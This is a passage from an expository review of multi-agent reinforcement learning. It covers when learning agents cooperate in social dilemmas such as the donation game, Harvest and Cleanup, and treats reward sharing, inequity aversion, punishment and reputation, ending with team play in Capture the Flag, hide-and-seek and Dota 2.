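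Q-learners don't always follow this gradient. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the donation game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can give the other a benefit $b$ at a smaller cost $c$ to itself. Even in a single round, two Q-learners can cooperate most of the time if both start with high estimates and rarely explore. While cooperation looks better, they seldom try defection, so their estimate of it is out of date. When defection looks better, they both switch, do badly and quickly lower that estimate again. They cooperate because they explore too little to learn that defecting would still earn more. This cooperation disappears once the exploration rate exceeds $1-\sqrt{c/b}$.

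### When patient learners cooperate

The gradient calculation holds the other player's probability fixed, but if the same two agents meet repeatedly, cooperating now may lead the other to cooperate later. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies selfish gradient learners that respond to their partner's last move. Suppose a partner's probability of cooperating is higher by $r$ after an agent cooperates than after it defects. One extra act of cooperation then lowers the agent's reward by $c$ now and raises it by $rb$ on average in the next round. If future rewards count as much as present ones, selfish learning favours cooperation once $r$ exceeds $c/b$.

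Geng and colleagues asked when Q-learners that discount the future would keep cooperating. They proved that a set of policies is stable if the action it prescribes has a strictly higher expected return than the alternatives in every situation. They then derived the conditions for stability in different settings. The table lists these conditions for agents that rarely explore, with examples for $c=1$ and, unless stated otherwise, $b=5$.

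| Setting and policy | Condition for stable cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner: cooperate until someone defects (grim trigger) | $\gamma > c/b$ | $\gamma > 0.20$ |
| Same partner: cooperate if both made the same move last time (win-stay, lose-shift) | $\gamma > c/(b-c)$ | $\gamma > 0.25$ |
| Changing partners: cooperate only with those in good standing, whose reputation is visible with probability $v$ | $\gamma v > c/b$ | $\gamma > 0.22$ if $v=0.9$ |
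| Shared environment: always cooperate, because any defection lowers the next benefit from $b_A$ to $b_B$ | $\gamma > c/(b_A-b_B)$ | $\gamma > 0.33$ if the benefit falls from 5 to 2 |

Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if defecting pays less than cooperating, which gives the condition in the table, $(b-c)(1+\gamma) > b$. Two agents that keep cooperating each get $b-c$ in this round and again in the next. An agent that defects gets $b$ now and nothing in the next round, when both defect. Both then return to cooperation because they made the same move. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not stable. An agent facing it does better by always cooperating if it is patient, or by always defecting if it isn't.

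Always defecting is also stable when exploration is rare, so the conditions don't guarantee that learners will learn to cooperate. But in simulations with $b=5$, $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.999$, agents that started out defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift, because random variation in their experience let them escape from defection.

The agents did not settle on grim trigger, although its condition looks easier to meet. The full condition, which accounts for exploration, also has an upper limit on patience. In this example, that limit is a discount factor of about 0.985 with 1% exploration. Above it, an agent would rather keep trying to cooperate after an accidental defection, in the hope that its partner happens to do the same.

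Patience doesn't rescue every prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the condition for win-stay, lose-shift with general payoffs:

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is $(5-3)/(3-1)=1$, and a discount factor is always below 1. One round of mutual defection is therefore too mild a punishment to deter a player who gains 2 immediately by defecting. Grim trigger could still sustain cooperation because it punishes for longer, but learners rarely seem to find it.

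Where the condition does hold, the initial estimates matter. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. Defection then earns less than the learner estimated, so its estimate for defecting drops until it is lower than its estimate for cooperating. Both players share one set of estimates in this proof, so they change their policies together, which makes coordination easier than it would be for two separate learners.

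Agents that never stop exploring don't settle on one policy for good. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore asked when two separate Q-learners would spend most of their time cooperating. They compared how easily random fluctuations could dislodge the agents from win-stay, lose-shift and from always defecting, which gave a threshold for the discount factor $\gamma$. With rare exploration, the threshold for the donation game is $2c/(b-c)$, twice what stability alone requires. For $b=5$ and $c=1$, cooperation should dominate once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game the threshold is 1.5, which $\gamma$ can't reach, so cooperation should never dominate.

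The threshold comes from a heuristic argument, but it predicted simulation results well. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each from ten starting points, for 200 million rounds per run. The predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. Grim trigger was almost absent throughout.

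These results seem to contradict the 2017 experiments, in which patient agents defected more, because the rewards arrive at different times in the two games. In the repeated donation game, defecting brings an immediate reward and later punishment, so patience favours cooperation. Patience favours attack in Gathering because firing the beam takes time now and brings apples later. The findings on batch size also seem to disagree, partly because the term is used in two ways. Geng and colleagues, who found that smaller batches help learners escape defection, use "batch" to mean the number of samples in a single update rather than a store of past experience.

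### How coherent were the pairs?

When apples were plentiful, the gatherers could have a high joint return without much coordination. When apples were scarce, the agents became aggressive. This lowered their joint return in the settings that passed the social dilemma check, because the check requires the joint return from mutual cooperation, $2R$, to exceed the joint return when both agents are aggressive, $2P$, or when only one is, $T+S$. The loss may have been modest in some settings, because one agent can still collect many of the apples that its absent rival would have eaten. The aggressive agents reacted closely to each other, but only to remove each other from play.

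With a high group bonus, the wolves learned to coordinate. Waiting beside the prey makes sense for a wolf only if its partner is coming. Hunting together also gave the wolves more reward per capture, although the paper doesn't compare the pair's joint return with what a central planner could achieve.

Neither pair passed a test for a single goal, but the experiments come close to being such a test, because the researchers changed the payoffs and retrained the agents, as the causal test requires. A single agent that controlled both gatherers and wanted as many apples as possible would have no reason to tag either of them, however scarce the apples were. Aggression rose when apples were scarce, which is evidence against a shared goal of maximising joint return.

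The wolves' behaviour fits such a goal better, but it also fits two selfish goals, because a higher bonus makes joint hunting more attractive to each wolf. Intermediate bonuses would be more informative. Suppose a joint capture takes twice as long as a lone one. Since both wolves collect the joint reward, hunting together is better for the pair once the bonus exceeds 1, but a wolf that could catch every prey alone would prefer to do so until the bonus exceeded 2. Wolves that reliably hunted together at a bonus of 1.5 would either be giving up an individual advantage for the sake of the pair or have learned that exploiting a partner brings only short-term gains.

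## Commons Harvest and Cleanup: many agents and a shared resource

In Gathering, two agents can fight over an apple, but a new one always grows in its place. In Commons Harvest and Cleanup, agents can destroy the supply of apples or fail to maintain it, which leaves fewer for the whole group. Researchers usually run these games with five to twelve agents, so an agent that holds back on its own achieves little, and most of the benefit goes to others.

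### Overuse and free-riding

In Commons Harvest (or Harvest), an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) set the chance of regrowth at 10% per step if more than four apples remain within two squares, 5% for three or four, 1% for one or two, and zero for none. So if agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves enough apples to regrow.

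Cleanup comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Apples grow in a field, while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when the waste passes a certain level. Each episode starts above that level, so at least one agent has to clean before any can eat. Cleaning brings no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent earns more by eating while others clean.

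Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up some of their own reward to provide something that everyone can use. Agents can cooperate in Harvest by accident, because they only have to refrain from eating, but cooperating in Cleanup takes active work.

Agents can also attack each other. In the 2017 version of Harvest, an agent hit by a beam leaves the game for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced this with a fine that subtracts 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's.

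### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues describe a group's behaviour with four measures. Suppose $N$ agents play for $T$ steps. Let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward and $t^i$ the average time at which it receives rewards. Let $I(o_t^i)$ be 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i},$$

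$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o_t^i)\right]}{T},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes.

Efficiency, $U$, is the joint return per step. Equality, $E$, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents get the same reward and $1/N$ if one agent gets everything.

Sustainability, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily scores about 500, while a group that eats everything at an even pace in the first 400 steps scores about 200. Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play. If twelve agents each spend a quarter of the episode out of play, $P$ is 9.

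### Depletion and recovery

Perolat and colleagues trained independent Q-learners much like those in Gathering. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naive phase lasted about 900 episodes. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across, which left plenty of apples for the supply to regrow. Efficiency was close to the highest it ever reached. The agents found no benefit in tagging each other and soon stopped.

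In the tragedy phase, each agent had become so good at finding apples that together they ate the last one about halfway through the episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as when the agents had acted at random.

The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. The agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were less scarce too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. With fewer agents active at any time, the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled tagging, groups often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, even late in training.

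Competition therefore first ruined the agents' joint return and then restored it. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses Harvest to study reputation, attributes the recovery to agents excluding rivals, not to voluntary restraint.

Perolat and colleagues also studied exclusion directly by letting only one agent out of twelve tag the others. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally depleted the rest of the map. An agent with its own territory benefits from leaving some apples unharvested because no other agent can eat them.

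When all agents could tag, rewards were much less equal on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, because those regions were easy to defend. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

The recovery also fell short of what the group could have achieved. Late in training, agents that tagged earned more than agents that didn't, no matter how many others tagged. The only equilibrium was therefore for everyone to tag, but the average return was highest when seven agents didn't tag.

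### Social dilemmas with many players

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with many players. Even if each of five agents has only two policies, there are 32 combinations. Hughes and colleagues therefore look only at how many agents cooperate. Let $C(k)$ be the payoff to an agent that cooperates when $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents do, and let $D(k)$ be the payoff to an agent that defects. In this notation, a game is a social dilemma if

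$$C(N-1) > D(0), \qquad C(N-1) > C(0),$$

and if defecting pays more than cooperating, $D(k) > C(k)$, when $k$ is small (fear), when $k$ is large (greed), or both. With two players, these are the conditions that Leibo and colleagues used for Gathering, except that they also required mutual cooperation to give the highest joint return.

For example, suppose five agents can each contribute 1 to a pool, which is then tripled and split equally among all five. If $k$ of the other agents contribute, an agent gets $C(k) = 3(k+1)/5 - 1$ by contributing and $D(k) = 3k/5$ by not contributing.

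| Other contributors ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Don't contribute** | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If everyone contributes, each agent gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 0. But a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the 1 it puts in, so not contributing is always better by 0.4, both when the others contribute (greed) and when they don't (fear).

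A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of cooperators. To draw one for each game, Hughes and colleagues created free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. The diagrams showed that both games are social dilemmas.

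### Individual and common reward

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these and several similar games to run quickly on graphics processors. They found that Harvest is mainly a problem of fear and Cleanup a problem of greed. On an open Harvest map, a single defector can ruin the harvest for everyone by eating the last apples in each patch, so restraint benefits an agent only if the others show it too. In Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents clean. Once enough agents are cleaning, another agent does better by eating apples.

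The researchers compared individual reward, common reward and several mixtures of the two. In a mixture, each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The table shows the average return for different weights on another agent's reward relative to one's own. A weight of 0 is individual reward and a weight of 1 is common reward.

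| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Selfish agents earned nothing in Cleanup. On the open Harvest map, they left about one apple on average, while agents with a common reward left about 24. Unlike the agents in the 2017 experiment, the selfish agents did not recover from the tragedy phase. One possible reason is that apples grew back more slowly, with a chance of at most 2.5% per step rather than 10%.

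The best return in Cleanup came from a weight of 0.5, at which each of the seven agents kept a quarter of its own reward and gave an eighth to each of the others. This worked much better than common reward, although results varied considerably between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent with a common reward struggles to tell which of its own actions helped, and can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

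Training agents to favor others too strongly can also be a problem. In another experiment, agents received a penalty unless nearly all the reward went to the others. On the open Harvest map, they left even more apples uneaten than agents with a common reward, and their return was only 255.

Language-model agents have the same incentive to free-ride. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), they cleaned the river at first but in later trials increasingly left the cleaning to each other.

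### Inequity aversion

Reward sharing works by giving each agent a stake in the others' success. Hughes and colleagues instead made agents dislike unequal outcomes. They used a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player's utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The first penalty applies when others have more than the player, and the second when the player has more than others. The researchers loosely compare them to envy and guilt.

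In the pool game, an agent that doesn't contribute ends up ahead of each contributor by 1, so with $k$ contributors its guilt penalty is $\beta k/4$. It gains 0.4 by not contributing, so it does better to contribute only if $\beta k/4 > 0.4$. With $\beta = 0.6$, this requires at least three of the other four agents to contribute. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than start it. Envy on its own makes contributing less attractive, because a contributor falls behind everyone who doesn't contribute.

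In Harvest and Cleanup, rewards arrive at different times. Comparing them step by step would make an agent look rich just because it ate an apple a moment ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore use a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes old rewards fade faster. At each step, the agent's reward is

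$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0).$$

Every agent can see the others' running totals. Apart from this extra term, the agents are ordinary independent learners. The strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

In Cleanup, guilt helped and envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, since it produces apples for the others to eat.

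In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. Suppose an envious agent has a running total of 4, one rival has 10, and the other three have 4 each. The envious agent's penalty is $\frac{5}{4} \times 6 = 7.5$ at every step. Fining the rival lowers the agent's own total by 1 and the rival's by 50. The agent is now 1 behind each of the other three, so its penalty falls to $\frac{5}{4} \times 3 = 3.75$. Agents that harvest too fast then learn to hold back, which protects the apples, but the group loses a large part of its reward to fines.

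Hughes and colleagues present most of these results in graphs, but *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives the final joint reward of inequity-averse agents as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. In that paper's own experiments, selfish agents reached 89 and 485. The comparison is rough because the inequity-averse agents come from different experiments. Both teams also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, since the others then did unusually well.

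Inequity aversion may work partly because it gives agents immediate feedback. The damage from overharvesting or neglecting the river shows up only later, when a learner can't easily link it to its earlier actions. But an inequity-averse agent receives a guilt penalty as soon as it gets ahead of the others. When the researchers delayed this extra reward signal, its benefit disappeared.

The method has two main weaknesses. Selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so guilt works only if most of the group has it. Agents also need to see each other's rewards, which they usually couldn't do outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the second requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to estimate how well the others are doing. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents produced more with these estimates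 than with the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. All agents in these experiments valued the same things, which makes such estimates easier.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave their agents both a preference for equality and a direct interest in others' rewards. These agents collected more than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally. In all these studies the researchers chose the preferences by hand, though other researchers have evolved such rewards through selection between groups.

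### Adaptive punishment

Envy gave agents in Harvest a reason to fine each other. For an ordinary selfish agent, punishing is another social dilemma, because the punisher alone gives up reward while everyone benefits from the better behaviour. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building a punishment rule into the agents.

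Each agent first trains a neural network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. The agent treats an action as defection if the network assigns that action a higher probability than random choice would. It punishes more harmful actions more severely. In a version of the pool game with partial contributions, an agent that gave nothing received the full fine, one that gave 0.1 received 79% of it, and one that gave 0.2 received 70%. Agents always punish defection at first, but less often if earlier punishments have failed to reduce it.

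In the original pool game, suppose each of the other four agents fines a defector $\delta$. Contributing then changes an agent's payoff by $-0.4 + 4\delta$, which is positive if $\delta$ exceeds 0.1. In simulations, all agents learned to contribute when $\delta$ was at least 0.3. At 0.2, they did so only if the cost of punishing was at most 0.4. The calculation does not capture this dependence on cost because it treats the cost of punishing as the same whether or not the agent contributes.

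Tang and colleagues tested the method on four smaller games instead of Harvest or Cleanup. In these games, agents collect coins, clear snow, hunt or forage for berries. The table shows the joint reward for the full method and for versions with one part removed.

| Game | Full method | Untrained defection network | Fixed punishment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
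| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Recognising harmful actions was essential. Adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment helped against agents that kept defecting whatever happened, because it avoided pointless punishment.

These figures leave out both the fines and the cost of imposing them. The researchers set the fine in each game high enough to offset the gain from defecting. The results are good evidence that selfish agents respond to well-aimed punishment, but they don't show whether such agents would learn to punish on their own.

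### Emergent reputation

Agents can also discourage defection by refusing to help those who have behaved badly. This requires less sacrifice than fining them, but agents must know how others have behaved. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) directly rewards agents in Cleanup for having a good reputation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead let agents work out for themselves what a reputation should mean.

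Each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a social network. It learns how to update and act on the ratings using only its reward from the game. The method does not specify that cooperation deserves a good rating.

The main tests used the donation game, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. In groups of ten, on a network where a few agents had many connections, agents cooperated 72.6% of the time. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. Cooperation did not emerge if agents relied only on gossip and couldn't update their ratings from their own experience.

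The result depended on the conditions. With the same amount of training, cooperation fell to 39.8% in groups of 30 and 33.6% in groups of 60, perhaps because gossip takes longer to spread. It fell to 47% when agents could misreport their ratings, and to 38% when everyone started with a perfect reputation. The method brought only a moderate improvement in the coin game. Like adaptive punishment, it has not been tested on Harvest or Cleanup.

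When every agent was connected to every other, the agents learned an unusual norm. They tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with those they had just defected against. Two such agents both cooperate in one round, earning 0.2 each, and both defect in the next, earning nothing, so they get half as much as they would by always cooperating.

Song and colleagues argue that this norm is stable. An agent that defects in a cooperative round gets 0.5 but loses 0.3 in the next, when it cooperates and its partner defects. Its total is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the norm. However, they consider only a single defection. Under the simplified rule they analyse, an agent's next move depends only on its own previous moves, so it would keep cooperating every other round with a partner that always defected. That partner would earn 0.25 per round on average instead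 of 0.1. The trained agents also use gossip, which might make such exploitation harder.

### A common goal or separate incentives?

Changing the agents' circumstances can help distinguish a group with a shared goal from a set of selfish agents. A group trying to collect as many apples as possible would leave some to regrow whether or not its members could tag each other. The groups in the 2017 Harvest experiment depleted their apples when they couldn't tag, which fits a set of selfish agents much better.

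The best evidence on inequity aversion comes from a small game that Hughes and colleagues built for two players in separate rooms. One player starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that destroys all the apples its rival hasn't yet collected. Pressing it brings no reward, but envious agents pressed it anyway. Two agents maximising their joint return would never do so. Envy helps the group in Harvest because the agents who get ahead are the ones who harvest too much, but in this game it harms the group.

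Guilt is closer to a common goal because it can lead agents to give up reward for others. In a related game, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. But guilt is an aversion to being ahead of others, so it gives an agent no reason to help someone already better off, even if helping would increase the joint return.

Under punishment and reputation, each agent still pursues its own goal, but different actions serve it. In the pool game, agents stopped contributing when fines were too small, although their contributions were still worth as much to the group. In the donation game, cooperation declined when gossip became unreliable, although the game's payoffs stayed the same. Agents that cared about the joint return would have had no reason to cooperate less in either case.

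Common reward gives agents the same goal, but it doesn't ensure that they pursue it well or that each of them benefits. In Cleanup, agents that kept some self-interest achieved almost twice the joint return of those with a fully common reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents in Cleanup to value the whole group's reward. In every group that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent received no reward of its own.

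## Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and Dota 2: teams that share a reward

A common reward was not enough to make agents in Cleanup work well together. In three well-known systems from 2018 and 2019, teammates shared a reward and also faced an opposing team, and they became highly coordinated. In two of the three games, they beat strong human players. As discussed earlier, these results are weak evidence about competition within a group, but they raise the question of whether a team coordinates because it has a rival or because its members share a reward.

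### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, a team scores by taking the flag from its opponents' base and carrying it home. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a version of this game in teams of two on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the screen from its own viewpoint and had no separate communication channel with its teammate.

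The result of a game comes only after 4,500 actions, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate capture a flag. A slower process adjusted the size of these rewards by regularly comparing pairs of agents. The agent less likely to win copied the other's policy and internal rewards, with occasional random changes. Teammates could value events differently, but selection favoured rewards that helped a team win.

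The researchers trained 30 agents together. For each game they picked one agent, added three others probably of similar skill, and split the four into teams at random. An agent's teammate in one game could be its opponent in the next, so it had to learn to work with many partners.

The agents learned to defend their own base, to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, and to follow a teammate who was carrying a flag. Following a teammate was common midway through training but rare by the end. In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. Some of this advantage came from aim rather than teamwork, since 80% of the agents' tags hit their target, compared with 48% for humans.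 When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than the humans.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used a simpler reward. At each step, every hider gets 1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Each team has one to three members, and agents can move boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

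The agents trained through self-play, starting with no knowledge of the game and no reward for using objects. The table shows the strategies they learned.

| New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
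| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

Hiders often divided the work of building a shelter, with each bringing its own box. Teams of two hiders also locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is weaker evidence of coordination, because extra hiders might lock more boxes even if they ignored each other. These agents all used copies of one neural network. When agents had separate networks, they went through the same six stages, but more slowly.

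### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controlled all five heroes on a team. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones. OpenAI estimated its total experience at about 45,000 years of play.

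The whole team received some rewards, such as those for destroying a tower or winning the game, while individual heroes received others, such as those for gaining gold or staying alive. The system then shared part of these individual rewards among teammates and subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which made the game zero-sum.

Early in training, the heroes favoured large group fights. Later they also concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when they were behind. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. These games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose which items to buy.

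Coordination did not always help the team. At one stage all five heroes stayed together on one of the three paths across the map, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other two. They would have earned more in the long run by splitting up. This resembles the coordination game in which two agents with a shared payoff get stuck at the worse equilibrium. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to paths and penalising them for leaving, but a later test found that this made little difference.

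Each hero in OpenAI Five had its own copy of the network, but all the copies received nearly the same observations, and part of the network combined information from all five. This made the system less like five separate agents. The Capture the Flag agents had to coordinate without this shared information, so their teamwork is better evidence about separate learners.

### How improving opponents set harder tasks

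Baker and colleagues attribute the progress in hide-and-seek to an autocurriculum, Leibo and colleagues' term for a series of challenges that agents create for each other. Each new strategy changed which behaviour was worth learning, even though the rules and rewards stayed the same. Seekers had little use for ramps until hiders built shelters. Once seekers started using ramps, hiders had a reason to lock them.

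An opponent of similar skill also makes each game more informative. Suppose a team gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and wins with probability $w$. The variance of its reward is

$$4w(1-w),$$

which is 1 when $w = 0.5$ but only 0.04 when $w = 0.99$. A team that almost always wins gets the same reward whether it plays well or badly, so it learns little. The Capture the Flag researchers matched agents accordingly. An opponent that an agent beat five times in six was only about a seventh as likely to be chosen as one that it beat half the time.

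The researchers tested one alternative to competition in the hide-and-seek world, rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents moved the boxes a lot when unfamiliarity depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents observed. Unlike competition, this method required the researchers to choose what was worth exploring. But the skills learned through competition were not very general. On five new tasks, such as placing boxes on marked spots, agents first trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and did better on only three, and the advantage was small.

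The autocurriculum also depended on the game. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers made the starting positions and layouts less varied, and they did not expect more than six strategies without changing the environment. Self-play has produced group tactics on a much larger scale. For example, *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) showed armies of hundreds of agents encircling their enemies, but did not measure their coordination.

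### Was it competition or the shared reward?

Improving opponents better explain why the teams kept learning than why teammates worked together. A lone hider also faces improving seekers. A hider on a team has a reason to help its teammates because it loses reward when a seeker finds any of them. Most plausibly, shared rewards made coordination worthwhile, and opponents made it harder and more varied.

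Jaderberg and colleagues provide some evidence that opponents aren't essential. They tested pairs of agents on a version of Capture the Flag with no opposing team, where the pair only had to collect flags efficiently. Agents trained without opponents captured 44 flags per match, agents trained on the full game captured 37, and the game's built-in bots captured 14. Agents with a simpler design captured 30 after training without opponents and 23 after training on the full game.

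These agents did have the advantage of training on the task used in the test, and they never had to learn to defend a flag. So although the comparison shows that two agents can learn to collect flags together without a rival, it doesn't show that opponents make teamwork worse.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five allows a more direct look at reward sharing, because its designers could adjust how much of each hero's reward went to its teammates. They called this setting team spirit, $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

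$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. The team's total is always 10, but its distribution depends on $\tau$.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned the reward | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The designers started with a low value, which let each hero first learn to move and fight, and raised it later. They ultimately wanted heroes to play for the team, which suggests a value of 1, but full sharing makes the credit assignment problem worse.

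The original training run eventually reached a team spirit of 1. A second run, which started from scratch with the final version of the game and software, began at 0.3 and rose gradually to 0.8 after about 13 days. Its designers had planned to go to 1 but stopped because the new system was already beating the original in over 98% of games. Full sharing was therefore not necessary for a very strong team, although the two runs differed in many other ways.

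Berner and colleagues also compared several values of team spirit in short training runs. A value of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected 1 to be best later but did not test this. Their comparison stopped at a skill rating of about 175. On the same scale, a simple scripted player was rated 105 and the version that beat OG was rated 254.

This is the closest any of the three projects came to isolating the effect of reward sharing, because the method of choosing opponents stayed the same. But the heroes were not fully selfish even at a team spirit of 0, since they all still received the team rewards for winning and destroying towers.

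Sharing the whole reward from the start can also work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains language-model agents on one collective reward. It cites earlier results from the strategy game StarCraft, where independent learners trained only on the team's reward matched methods designed to work out each agent's contribution.

### How much sharing the prisoner's dilemma needs

The same kind of weight can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let each player receive $(1-t)$ of its own payoff plus $t$ times the average of the two payoffs. The first player's objective becomes

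$$U_1 = (1-t)V_1 + t\,\frac{V_1+V_2}{2} = \left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right)V_1 + \frac{t}{2}V_2.$$

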